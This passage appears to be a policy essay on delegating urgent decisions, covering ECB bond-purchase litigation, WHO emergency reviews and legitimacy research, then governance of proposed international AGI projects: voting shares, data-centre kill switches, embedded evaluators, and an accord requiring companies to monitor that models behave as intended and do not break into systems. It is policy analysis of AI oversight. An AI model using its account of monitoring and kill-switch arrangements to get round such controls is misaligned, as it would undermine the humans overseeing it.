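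Nobody in the case disputed the ECB's claim that the announcement alone had achieved the intended effect. The judgment came 33 months after the announcement, but a ruling against the ECB would still have removed the promise and might have revived the panic. Judges may therefore feel much the same pressure to let an emergency measure stand whether they review it years later or the next day.

The second case, *Weiss*, concerned a much larger programme. In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds in most euro countries, roughly in line with the capital key, to raise inflation towards 2 per cent. The Court upheld this public sector purchase programme (PSPP) too (Court of Justice of the EU, *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds*, 2018). It again looked for manifest errors and found none in the ECB's economic analysis or its definition of price stability. It went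 a little further than in *Gauweiler* by holding that the ECB may adopt a measure even if it foresees and knowingly accepts the effects on economic policy, because the ECB can't influence inflation without influencing the economy.

### The German judgment of May 2020

National courts normally apply the rulings they receive from the European Court of Justice, but on 5 May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to do so. It found the Court of Justice's review of proportionality "not comprehensible" and declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers (Federal Constitutional Court, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences*, 2020). The German court then carried out its own review and concluded that the ECB had also exceeded its powers.

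The German judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's costs. By November 2019 the programme had grown to about €2.1 trillion. It let governments borrow more cheaply, took risky bonds off banks' balance sheets, cost savers money and kept unprofitable companies alive. The judges said that nobody could tell whether the ECB had compared these effects with the benefits, and that no court could check without documents. They did not say that the effects outweighed the benefits. They also did not find that the programme financed governments illegally, although they had considerable concerns about how the Court of Justice had applied its own safeguards.

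A German court cannot give the ECB orders, so the court imposed conditions on Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. After three months at most, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the programme and plan the sale of the bonds it already held, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision with a convincing assessment of proportionality. The German government and parliament had to press the ECB for that assessment.

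The ECB replied to the judgment the same day that it remained "fully committed" to doing everything necessary within its mandate (ECB 2020). At its scheduled meeting on 3 and 4 June, the Governing Council discussed the costs and benefits of its purchases at length. The Bundesbank handed ECB papers, some of them classified, to the finance ministry on 26 June, and members of parliament could read them in a secure room. The purchases continued throughout, and on 2 July, 58 days after the judgment, a broad majority of the German parliament declared itself satisfied.

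Two sets of complainants asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to decide whether the ECB's assessment was good enough, and one of them also asked to see the documents. The court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) reports that the judges dismissed both applications. They held that the government and parliament had wide latitude in deciding how to comply, and that these proceedings were not the place for a full review of the assessment. ING's Carsten Brzeski told Reuters (2021) that the court was slowly losing its role as "lender of last resort for German euro critics".

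The dispute between the courts took longer to settle. In June 2021 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany for challenging the primacy of EU law, as Euronews' *Brussels begins legal action against Germany over controversial ECB ruling* (2021) reported. It closed them on 2 December, after Germany made what Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’* calls "very strong" commitments to respect that primacy. The commitments settled the dispute politically more than legally, because a government cannot promise how its constitutional court will rule.

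The German judges had said expressly that their ruling did not cover pandemic measures. But they had accepted that the older programme was not disguised government financing partly because the ECB bought no more than a third of any bond issue and kept to the capital key. The ECB's pandemic purchases could depart from both limits. The German campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille argued in *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)* that the pandemic programme was therefore presumably unconstitutional. Opponents filed a complaint with Germany's constitutional court, but no court stopped the programme. The ECB ended net purchases under the programme in March 2022 and reinvestments at the end of 2024.

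### Who defines the mandate

The German judges mainly objected that the Court of Justice, by looking only for manifest errors, let the ECB gradually expand its powers "on its own authority". In an article on *Weiss*, van der Sluis (2019) similarly saw a growing unwillingness to review the ECB strictly.

The two Luxembourg judgments lend this some support, because each approved a particular set of limits and the ECB later dropped some of them. In 2015 the Court relied on the ECB's assurance that it would not announce the volume of its purchases. The ECB did announce monthly totals under the programme in *Weiss*, and the Court accepted this as long as no investor could be sure of selling a particular bond. The Court also relied in 2015 on the condition that a country accept a reform programme, and in 2018 on purchases not being selective. The instrument the ECB created in 2022 is selective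 and does not require such a programme. This does not prove that the ECB broke the law, since different safeguards may serve the same purpose.

The usual argument against close review by courts is that judges cannot remake economic judgments. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General in *Gauweiler*, thought courts should be cautious because they lack the ECB's expertise and experience. The ECB also could not run a single monetary policy if courts in 21 euro countries each decided what it may do, and the German judges acknowledged that such rulings could undermine the uniform application of EU law.

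The reply is convincing about forecasts, because no judge could have known in 2015 whether a smaller programme would have raised inflation as quickly. It is less convincing about the limits of the mandate, which are a legal question, or about whether the ECB considered the costs at all. Judges can check the second point from the documents without doing any economics. *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making* (Egidy, 2021) describes the German judgment as procedural in this sense, though the judges also said they might review the substance in a future case.

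Procedural review is limited because a large institution with hundreds of economists can write plausible reasons for almost any decision. It still makes a decision's drawbacks harder to ignore and gives later critics stated reasons to challenge.

The German judges also held that the longer a programme lasts and the larger it grows, the more thoroughly the ECB must weigh its effects. This rule would suit emergency powers well, and a court could apply it to any fast decision. It would accept brief reasons for what a committee did overnight but ask for much fuller ones if the committee renewed the measure a year later, with more time and better evidence.

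### WHO, where no court can rule

No court reviews the World Health Organization's decisions on emergencies. If a state disputes how WHO applied the International Health Regulations, the dispute goes to the annual assembly of member states. After each of WHO's two worst recent crises, governments instead asked for a review by an independent panel.

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people. In March 2015 Margaret Chan, then Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), appointed six experts, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, to review WHO's response. In July they reported that WHO had unjustifiably delayed declaring an emergency, despite warnings from its own staff and others between May and July 2014. They thought that WHO lacked both the capacity and the culture to run an emergency operation, and that its leaders had not been independent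 and courageous enough in dealing with governments. They also criticized governments, because nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

The panel proposed a single emergency centre within WHO, an independent board to oversee it, a contingency fund, higher dues, an intermediate level of alert, and penalties for countries that restricted travel without good reason. Governments created the fund in 2015, with a target of $100 million, and in 2016 they set up a unified emergency programme with an oversight committee. They raised dues by 3 per cent in 2017, less than the 5 per cent the panel had suggested. They did not adopt the intermediate alert or the penalties.

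In May 2020 the assembly asked for a review of the response to COVID-19. Tedros chose two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, who picked the other members of the Independent Panel. In its May 2021 report, the panel found that Tedros could have declared an emergency eight days sooner. It criticized governments more, and called February 2020 a lost month because most of them waited to see what would happen while the virus spread.

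It blamed part of the delay on the Regulations, which it thought were designed more to prevent unnecessary restrictions on trade and travel than to prompt quick action. It recommended that WHO be able to publish information about an outbreak without the affected government's consent and send investigators at short notice. It wanted declarations to follow published criteria and a precautionary approach, and Directors-General to serve a single seven-year term so that they would not need governments' votes for re-election. It also wanted members' dues to cover two-thirds of WHO's base budget.

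Governments agreed in 2022 to raise the dues in stages towards half of the base budget, and in 2025 they adopted a pandemic treaty, which the panel had also wanted. They did not accept the single term or the right of access. On publication, they accepted only the amendment under which WHO "should" share information if a state refuses its help.

Neither panel could compel a government to hand over documents, and in each case the official under review had appointed the members or chosen the chairs. Both panels still published findings that embarrassed that official, which is some evidence of their independence.

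### Parliamentary questions to the ECB

The ECB's President appears before the European Parliament's economics committee about four times a year, and the ECB presents an annual report to the whole Parliament. Members may also send written questions, and the ECB publishes its replies. Parliament votes each year on a resolution about the ECB's work, and the ECB responds to it in writing.

The European Parliament has little leverage over the ECB, whereas the US Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary law. EU leaders must consult Parliament before appointing members of the ECB's Executive Board, but they may ignore its opinion. In October 2012 Parliament voted against Yves Mersch, mainly because the Board had no women, and the leaders appointed him the following month. At Parliament's hearings with the ECB President, each MEP has only a few minutes, which makes it easy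 for the President to give a general answer.

It is hard to find an interest rate decision or bond purchase that a hearing changed, though officials who expect awkward questions may avoid some decisions without anyone noticing. There is stronger evidence that pressure from Parliament made the ECB more open. Parliament had asked for years for minutes of the Governing Council's meetings, and in 2015 the ECB began to publish accounts of its discussions. It also had other reasons, since most large central banks already did so. Without those accounts, outsiders would know much less about the disagreements on the night of 18 March 2020.

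The German parliament obtained more information in 58 days, including classified papers, than the European Parliament usually gets from a hearing. It had no more authority over the ECB than the European Parliament has, but a court had set a deadline, and the Bundesbank would have had to leave the programme if the deadline was missed.

### Which reviews changed later behaviour

The German judgment seems to have changed how the ECB justifies its decisions. In its July 2021 strategy, the Governing Council committed to assessing whether its measures are proportionate and what side effects they have. The instrument it approved a year later requires such an assessment before any purchase. Friedrich Heinemann, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, credits the judges with forcing the ECB to address the arguments against its purchases. There is less evidence that the judgment changed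 how much the ECB bought. At its June 2020 meeting, the ECB judged its existing purchases worthwhile and enlarged the pandemic programme.

After the Ebola panel faulted WHO for delay, the organization decided much more quickly on the Zika virus. Chan convened a committee on 1 February 2016 and declared an emergency that day, while scientists were still unsure whether the virus caused birth defects. WHO only partly applied the lesson when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It sent staff and money quickly, but Tedros took almost a year to declare an emergency. He acted faster over monkeypox in 2022 and Ebola in 2026, probably partly because of the criticism in the 2021 report, though the politics were also easier.

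In these cases the official or committee could make the change alone by writing fuller reasons or calling a meeting sooner. Governments were also willing to reorganize WHO's staff and, more slowly, to pay higher dues. They were much less willing to accept recommendations that restricted them, such as penalties for unjustified travel bans or a right of access for investigators. The reviews may therefore have shortened decision time at WHO, but they have done less to shorten recognition time, which still depends largely on what governments detect and choose to report.

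## What delegation costs in legitimacy

A court can find that a delegate stayed within its mandate, and evaluators can find that it did its job well, but the people affected may still think that someone else should have made the decision. Delegating a fast decision can damage its legitimacy in five ways:

- The people who bear the consequences may have no say. Banco Popular's shareholders lost everything overnight without a hearing.
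- A choice about who gains and who loses can look like a technical matter, as when the European Central Bank applied a rule about collateral and Greece had to close its banks.
- Similar countries may get different treatment, which the International Monetary Fund's evaluators found in a few of its pandemic loans.
- Powers that a body acquires in an emergency may outlast it.
- Those who feel wronged may later turn on the organization itself, as the United States did when it left the World Health Organization.

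Philosophers usually call power legitimate if its holder has a right to use it, while survey researchers call it legitimate if people believe the holder has that right. People can hate a careful central bank and like one that oversteps its mandate, so a backlash doesn't prove that a decision was illegitimate in the first sense.

### Experts who have to make political choices

Expert bodies claim authority because they know more than other people. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, argues that this claim breaks down in a crisis, when the evidence is thin and every option affects trade, civil liberties or jobs. Weighing these effects against each other is a political task. An expert body that takes it on cannot fully justify its decision by science and has no political process to point to, so the decision may look unjustified on both scientific and political grounds.

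His main examples are two WHO decisions that went wrong in opposite directions. When swine flu spread in 2009, WHO had a pandemic plan with six phases, each with its own criteria and recommended measures, so officials could present their decisions as the automatic result of rules that scientists had approved. But the planners had a deadly bird flu in mind, and swine flu turned out to be mild for most people. WHO still kept raising the alert. It published a new plan that left out severity and deleted a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website. It then had to insist that this was a mild pandemic. If the criteria did not fit the disease, the measures attached to them probably didn't either. WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which fed suspicions about their ties to drug companies.

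During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO's headquarters at first left the response to its regional office for Africa, where the region's governments appoint the director. On 20 July an airline passenger carried the virus from Liberia to Lagos, and WHO treated this as the point when a regional problem became international. Heath calls this justification "paper thin". The health regulations require only a risk of international spread, and the disease was already in three countries.

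Heath proposes three remedies. Under "managed decentralization", WHO would convene its emergency committee much earlier but leave the response to national authorities and expert networks until they were overwhelmed. "Epistemic openness" means choosing members whose expertise covers the decision's consequences, so that a committee whose advice affects human rights and economies would not consist only of doctors and epidemiologists. The public could comment on appointments during a trial period. "Forced dissent" would require each member to write down before the meeting what they would do and why, and perhaps what evidence would change their mind. During the swine flu pandemic, the committee decided everything by consensus, and the Director-General's draft statement circulated while the members were still meeting.

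Forced dissent seems the best of these for urgent decisions, because it takes each member perhaps an hour. The monkeypox committee of July 2022 showed that open disagreement can be useful, since its report gave the arguments on both sides and outsiders could judge Tedros's choice against them. A broader committee is harder to assemble quickly, and an economist or a human rights lawyer does not represent the people affected any more than an epidemiologist does. Heath admits that a contest between experts is only a substitute for democratic debate, though he thinks it may be the best one available. Managed decentralization is the riskiest, because a government that is losing control of an outbreak is often the last to admit it. Requiring national systems to fail first could therefore delay a declaration by weeks, even if a committee is already monitoring the outbreak.

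He also thinks people overrate speed. Emergencies usually last for months, so a body can revisit its early decisions as it learns more. This is true of epidemics and bond purchases, but not of a bank that has to be sold before morning.

### Limiting delegation to settled goals

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would limit what experts decide rather than change who the experts are. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he defends independent agencies, as Majone does, because they make promises more believable. He argues that elected lawmakers should set up such an agency only if society broadly agrees on the goal, outsiders can tell whether the agency has met it, and there is good reason to expect its tools to work. In his view, the agency should not make big choices about who gets what or about society's basic values. Tucker also wants lawmakers to settle in advance what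 happens if an agency could contain a crisis only by going beyond its mandate.

Keeping inflation low passes this test where most people want stable prices, but deciding which country's taxpayers should carry the risk of an Italian default does not. Every change in interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers, so the result depends heavily on which choices count as big. On one reasonable reading, an agency may accept redistribution as a side effect of pursuing its goal but may not choose who benefits. Even this reading is hard to apply to March 2020, when the ECB's Executive Board could decide whose bonds to buy first in order to keep monetary policy working across the euro area.

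The ECB's promise of September 2012 to buy government bonds came close to what Tucker recommends, because the ECB would have had to wait for elected governments to agree on a reform programme before buying. His limits protect legitimacy partly by giving up speed in the disputes where governments are slowest.

### When emergency powers stay

In a crisis, some international bodies exceed their mandates without waiting for lawmakers. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, calls this an "authority leap". The body justifies the leap as necessary. The leap leaves it with fewer checks from other institutions, or leaves the people and states under it with fewer rights. He distinguishes an authority leap from mission creep, in which officials slowly take on new tasks that governments hardly notice. A leap happens in the open, and usually at least the strongest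 states accept it.

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, WHO's rules did not let it publish information about an outbreak without the affected state's approval. But Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, publicly criticized China, and WHO advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to ten areas in Canada, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, but human-to-human transmission ended within months. In 2005, governments wrote powers similar to those WHO had used into the International Health Regulations.

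After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to adopt rules against the financing of terrorism, many of them taken from a convention that only a minority of states had ratified. Until then the Council had dealt with particular conflicts and had not made general laws. It made more such laws in 2004, 2014 and 2017.

Kreuder-Sonnen's third example is the "Troika" of the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF, which set the terms of the euro rescue loans. Greece, Portugal and Ireland received detailed lists of reforms to health care, education and labour law. In 2015, Greece also had to let the Troika review, and potentially veto, economic legislation before its parliament could pass it.

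These measures burdened some countries much more than others. The United States largely wrote the 2001 resolution to match its own laws, so it had nothing to change. Weaker democracies had to tighten their security laws, and some governments in developing countries used the new rules against their domestic opponents. In the euro area, the creditor countries put their taxpayers' money at risk, but the debtors had to rebuild their institutions. SARS fits this pattern less well, since the warnings hurt China and Canada, neither of which is weak.

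Kreuder-Sonnen argues that emergency powers tend to last because the strongest states usually gain from them and can block attempts to reverse them. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority protect the status quo. In international law, a precedent can become the rule if enough states go along with it. Courts also hesitate to strike down a measure during a crisis. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, upheld the euro area's permanent rescue fund in 2012.

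But some of these powers do shrink. Kreuder-Sonnen tries to explain when in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations article summarizing his later book. Those who gained from a power argue for keeping it, those who lost argue for ending it, and each side tries to persuade a wider audience that the measure is or isn't proportionate. The defenders do better if most people still see a serious threat and can see that the measure works, while the critics do better if the threat has faded and the measure violates widely accepted individual rights.

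He tests this on two Security Council actions after 2001. In both cases the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep the new power, so differences in their support cannot explain why the results differed. In 2004, when the Council proposed to make general law again, states including Brazil, India and Pakistan objected. Their objections failed. Fear of terrorists with nuclear or chemical weapons was strong, and the measure limited the rights of states more than those of individuals. The Council's blacklist of terrorist suspects, by contrast, froze people's assets without giving them access to a court. Between 2006 and 2012, as fear of terrorism declined, a few campaigning groups gained the support of governments, lawyers and judges. The Council gave in and added some protections for the people listed.

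The comparison is well chosen, but the difference probably depended on judicial power as well as persuasion. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the EU measures that carried out the blacklist. If European governments could no longer lawfully freeze assets, the list would lose much of its effect, whatever the wider audience thought. Critics of the Council's lawmaking had no court on their side that could block it in this way.

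WHO's experience fits the theory better. The SARS measures seemed to work against a frightening disease, and states made them permanent. After swine flu, which seemed less frightening in hindsight, a backlash led to several restrictions on WHO's authority. This is a problem for emergency officials because nobody can know at the start how severe a new disease will be, and an official who stops one early may appear to have overreacted.

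Kreuder-Sonnen thinks a drastic emergency measure can be legitimate if it is a last resort and achieves something that milder measures could not. That argument can justify only exceptional measures, so permanent powers need some form of democratic approval. By this standard, WHO's powers look more legitimate than the Security Council's, because member states negotiated and adopted the 2005 regulations, even if some did so grudgingly.

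### Ruling by necessity

Jonathan White, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, is more critical of emergency politics as a whole. He set out his case in *Politics of Last Resort*, a book about the EU. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021) discusses it alongside Kreuder-Sonnen's book. The two theorists agree that in emergency politics, officials break with laws or established norms, supposedly for a short time, and justify this by saying that extreme circumstances left them no choice.

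White emphasizes unwritten norms, which officials can break without doing anything illegal. He also thinks that power in the EU's crises was spread across many institutions, in "a dispersed emergency regime rather than a clearly authored state of exception". This makes it hard for voters to know whom to blame. In confidential letters to Italy and Spain in August 2011, for example, the ECB asked for budget cuts that the national governments then had to defend as their own.

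Claiming that a policy is unavoidable does damage of its own, because it leaves opponents little to debate except whether leaders are telling the truth. White thinks this helps populists, who can answer a "politics of necessity" with a "politics of volition" by promising to act by choice. Astrid Séville, another contributor to the forum, adds that politicians who keep pleading necessity end up looking powerless.

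Séville is less convinced that today's crises are true exceptions. When she wrote in April 2021, Germany had governed its pandemic under an existing law on infectious diseases, and its courts had sometimes ruled against the restrictions. This suggests that White's criticism applies much less to powers that lawmakers have defined in advance and judges can review. The Single Resolution Board works under such rules, and it sold Banco Popular without having to claim that necessity overrode the law. The Troika had much less of this protection. WHO has emergency rules but no court, so it lacks the judicial review that Germany had.

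### What survey experiments show

These theories describe what people might reasonably object to, but not how much ordinary citizens mind. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested this with an online survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. They randomly assigned people to seven groups. Six groups each read a short statement praising a different quality of an international organization, and the seventh read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated this for the UN's work on armed conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF.

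| Quality that the statement praised | Average gain in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six gains were statistically significant but modest, although the largest was about as big as the gap in confidence between the Security Council and the IMF among people who had read no statement. The gains differ too little from one another to support a firm ranking. People seem to care about both how an organization decides and what it achieves, so a delegate cannot count on good results alone to win acceptance.

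The results varied by organization. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF; the exception, praise for an equal say, had no clear effect. For the UN's work on conflict, only the two statements about democracy made a difference, and for climate change none did. Small effects were harder to detect because there were fewer answers for each organization.

Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, extended the analysis to four regional organizations, including the EU. Procedure and performance both mattered again, but fewer of the qualities mattered for regional organizations than for global ones. The study covers the same four countries and appears to use the same survey, so it broadens the earlier findings but provides little independent confirmation of them. Dellmuth and Tallberg stress that most citizens have no direct experience of international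 organizations and depend on what political leaders tell them. A government that dislikes a decision can therefore do much to shape how legitimate the decision looks.

Neither study shows whether faster decisions reduce trust. The closest evidence is a statement that the IMF "responds on time to financial crises", which apparently raised confidence, since every statement about the IMF did so except the one about an equal say. But people like to hear that an organization is punctual, and participants were not told that the IMF was on time because an official acted alone or because the affected country had no time to object. A better test would describe the same decision to everyone, but vary how well it turned out and whether an independent official made it overnight or ministers made it a week later. The experiments also measured reactions within minutes of reading a sentence or so, whereas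 people can argue about real decisions for years.

### Trust in the ECB

The European Commission has for many years used its Eurobarometer survey to ask people whether they tend to trust the ECB. About half of the people in the euro area did before the financial crisis, but only about a third did at the low point around 2013 and 2014. Trust then recovered slowly, to above 40 per cent by the end of the decade.

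Trust in the ECB began to fall in 2008, so the emergency purchases of government bonds, which began in May 2010, did not start the decline. Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca (2013) examined individual answers to the survey and attributed the fall to the worsening economy, a wider loss of trust in the European project, and the troubles of the banks, with which people associated the ECB. The promise of September 2012 calmed investors within weeks, but public trust stayed low while unemployment was high.

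These figures can't separate the effects of acting fast from those of acting late, because the ECB did both in the same years. They also combine people who distrusted the ECB for opposite reasons, such as Germans who thought it was giving away taxpayers' money and Greeks who thought it had deprived their banks of funding. And governments, not survey respondents, decide whether to fund or leave an organization.

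### The cost of acting too late

Defenders of fast delegation reply that an organization that fails in an emergency loses legitimacy too. The 2014 Ebola epidemic supports this view. Heath records calls to dismantle WHO, and a *Wall Street Journal* editorial argued that governments should stop funding it and pay for "a more serious and capable institution" instead. The fall in trust in the ECB during the recession also supports it, since people seem to have judged the bank largely by the state of the economy.

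Organizations do not always lose powers when they fail, however. Governments strengthened WHO after its deadly delay over Ebola but restricted it after its false alarm over swine flu. A WHO official who cared only about the organization's authority might conclude that waiting was safer, even if people died as a result.

The reply is a convincing argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that an independent official should have the final word. The IMF's Executive Board, whose members represent governments, can also decide within days. States may also be able to limit the loss of legitimacy without much delay. Writing dissents takes hours, and publishing reasons may take a day. WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014 lasted months, so a few more hours of procedure would hardly have mattered. A few hours matter far more when a bank is failing or a market is collapsing. In those cases, states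 have to settle beforehand who will bear the losses, because there is no time to consult those people during the crisis.

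## Who would decide in the proposed international AI projects

Companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. No intergovernmental organization is known to be doing so. International AI projects exist only as proposals, and one of the most concrete gives a detailed account of how countries would vote but hardly any detail about who could act overnight. In 2026 governments and companies agreed on a few more modest arrangements, which mostly let people inform others rather than make decisions.

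### Laboratories and monopolies

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is a blueprint for one from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed institution would give leading researchers excellent equipment and "research autonomy" to build AI that people can trust.

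Research autonomy determines who chooses the experiments, but not who may stop them. At CERN, a Director-General runs the laboratory, and a council in which each member state has one vote decides most matters by simple majority. If an AI laboratory copied these rules, Slovakia would have as many votes as Germany, and a country that had paid for most of the computers might not accept having only one vote.

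The EU has started a smaller scheme called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if it is well designed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre Europe needs.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do almost any task a person can.) They left out the detailed rules for enforcing the ban on everyone else. Decision rules matter more for a monopoly, because no other developer can do the work if its governing body is deadlocked.

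The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would restrict large AI training runs instead of setting up a joint project. The agreement's technical body would track AI chips and check how their owners used them, which is closer to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors than to that of an executive running a laboratory.

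The campaign proposal *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* would raise money from governments, pension funds and private investors, but use non-voting shares to limit private funders' influence. A plan modelled on a satellite organization would also use non-voting shares, and has much more detailed voting rules.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years.

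*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, adapts this model and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought presents it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. They are still worth working through because problems are easier to see in a specific proposal than in a vague one.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Other countries, including China, could join. Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project without its permission.

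Votes would depend on equity, the share of the project that each member owns. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that refrained from training large models without permission and from attacking members. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

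Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2 per cent each, so a founder such as New Zealand might not qualify for a seat.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought defends this partly because it would allow "swifter decision-making". But the speed would come from letting one government outvote all the others, not from delegating to an independent official. How quickly the project acted would therefore depend on how quickly the US government could agree on what it wanted.

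Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company to hire, what values and limits to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it). Amending the treaty and enforcing its rules would also count as major decisions.

The draft treaty does not specify whether the two-thirds needed for major decisions means two-thirds of all equity or only of shares with votes. This determines how much the rule restrains the United States. If all equity counts, the nine founders would have 67 per cent between them and would have to be almost unanimous until other countries bought shares. If only shares with votes count and only the founders have any, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or nearly 78 per cent, and could make every major decision alone until other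 countries bought more than 11 per cent of the equity. If companies bought the available shares first, American control would last longer.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard, which requires two-thirds of the founding members to also agree to major decisions. The United States would then need support from at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty omits this condition. A real treaty based on the proposal should restore it, since it works however the shares are counted.

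Neither version would let the other members outvote the United States. With 52 per cent of the vote, it could block any major decision, including one to enforce the rules against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem in challenge inspections by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote.

### Kill switches and missing officials

The plan relies on physical controls to guard against the United States taking over the project. Half the computing power would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

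A kill switch would be the fastest power to use in the plan, because it would need no meeting. If any one leader could use it, New Zealand's prime minister alone could stop a project that might cost trillions of dollars. If several leaders had to agree, they would need a way to reach each other and decide within minutes. Forethought does not choose between these options, and the draft treaty does not mention the switches.

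| Decision | Who would decide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model or releasing its weights | Countries with two-thirds of the votes; in the summary, also six of the nine founders | Whether shares without votes count towards the total |
| Anything not listed as major | A simple majority, so the United States alone | Whether this covers pausing a training run or withdrawing a model |
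| Shutting down a data centre | Leaders of the founding members | Whether one leader is enough, and who may restart it |
| Unlocking the weights | Two-thirds of the founders | Whether they could lock them again once a model was running |
| Declaring that AGI exists | An expert committee, if necessary | Who appoints the experts, and whether anyone can overrule them |
| Allowing a member to train a large model itself | The organization | Which part of it replies, and by when |

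The expert committee is the only technical committee in the plan that would decide anything. Its finding on whether AGI had been developed would matter because the treaty is interim, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first. A government that liked the interim terms would therefore have a reason to want experts who were hard to convince that AGI had been developed.

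The plan has no counterpart to the WHO Director-General or the IMF's Managing Director. The company that built the AI would presumably make many of the daily decisions, as COMSAT did for satellites, under a board in which one government had a majority. Describing the series that includes the plan, Forethought says that letting the United States "call the shots day to day" makes the project more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. That is probably right, and the United States would have little reason to accept less if it were ahead in AI. But the other members would learn of an emergency from the US government and the company, which are the parties most likely to be embarrassed by it.

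The plan also sets no deadline for decisions and no fixed period for objections. This may do little harm when governments are deciding whether to deploy a model, because it isn't deployed until two-thirds agree. Delay could do more harm when a dangerous model is already running, because it keeps running while governments talk.

The draft treaty requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", which would need two-thirds of the votes to pass. AI companies use this term for a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions each would require. Such a policy could serve as a mandate if it named an official who had to halt development when a model acquired one of these abilities. The draft does not name such an official or say who would determine that a model had acquired one.

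### Evaluators and auditors inside companies

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies that develop frontier AI. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could notice a problem while a model was still in training, which might shorten recognition time. But the company's managers would still decide whether to stop, unless the company had also promised to do so when an evaluator objects. The managers could also end the evaluator's access, much as Iran did with the nuclear inspectors, though a company that did so soon after making a public promise would be expected to explain why.

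On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

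IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
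- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The auditor may only provide information. The board committee comes closest to being able to decide, since directors can give orders to managers. But it covers only one company, and directors normally answer to shareholders, so no government or affected country would have a say.

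Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards and agree with it to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a business that sells such assessments, so she stands to gain from stricter standards, but her description is accurate. The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports.

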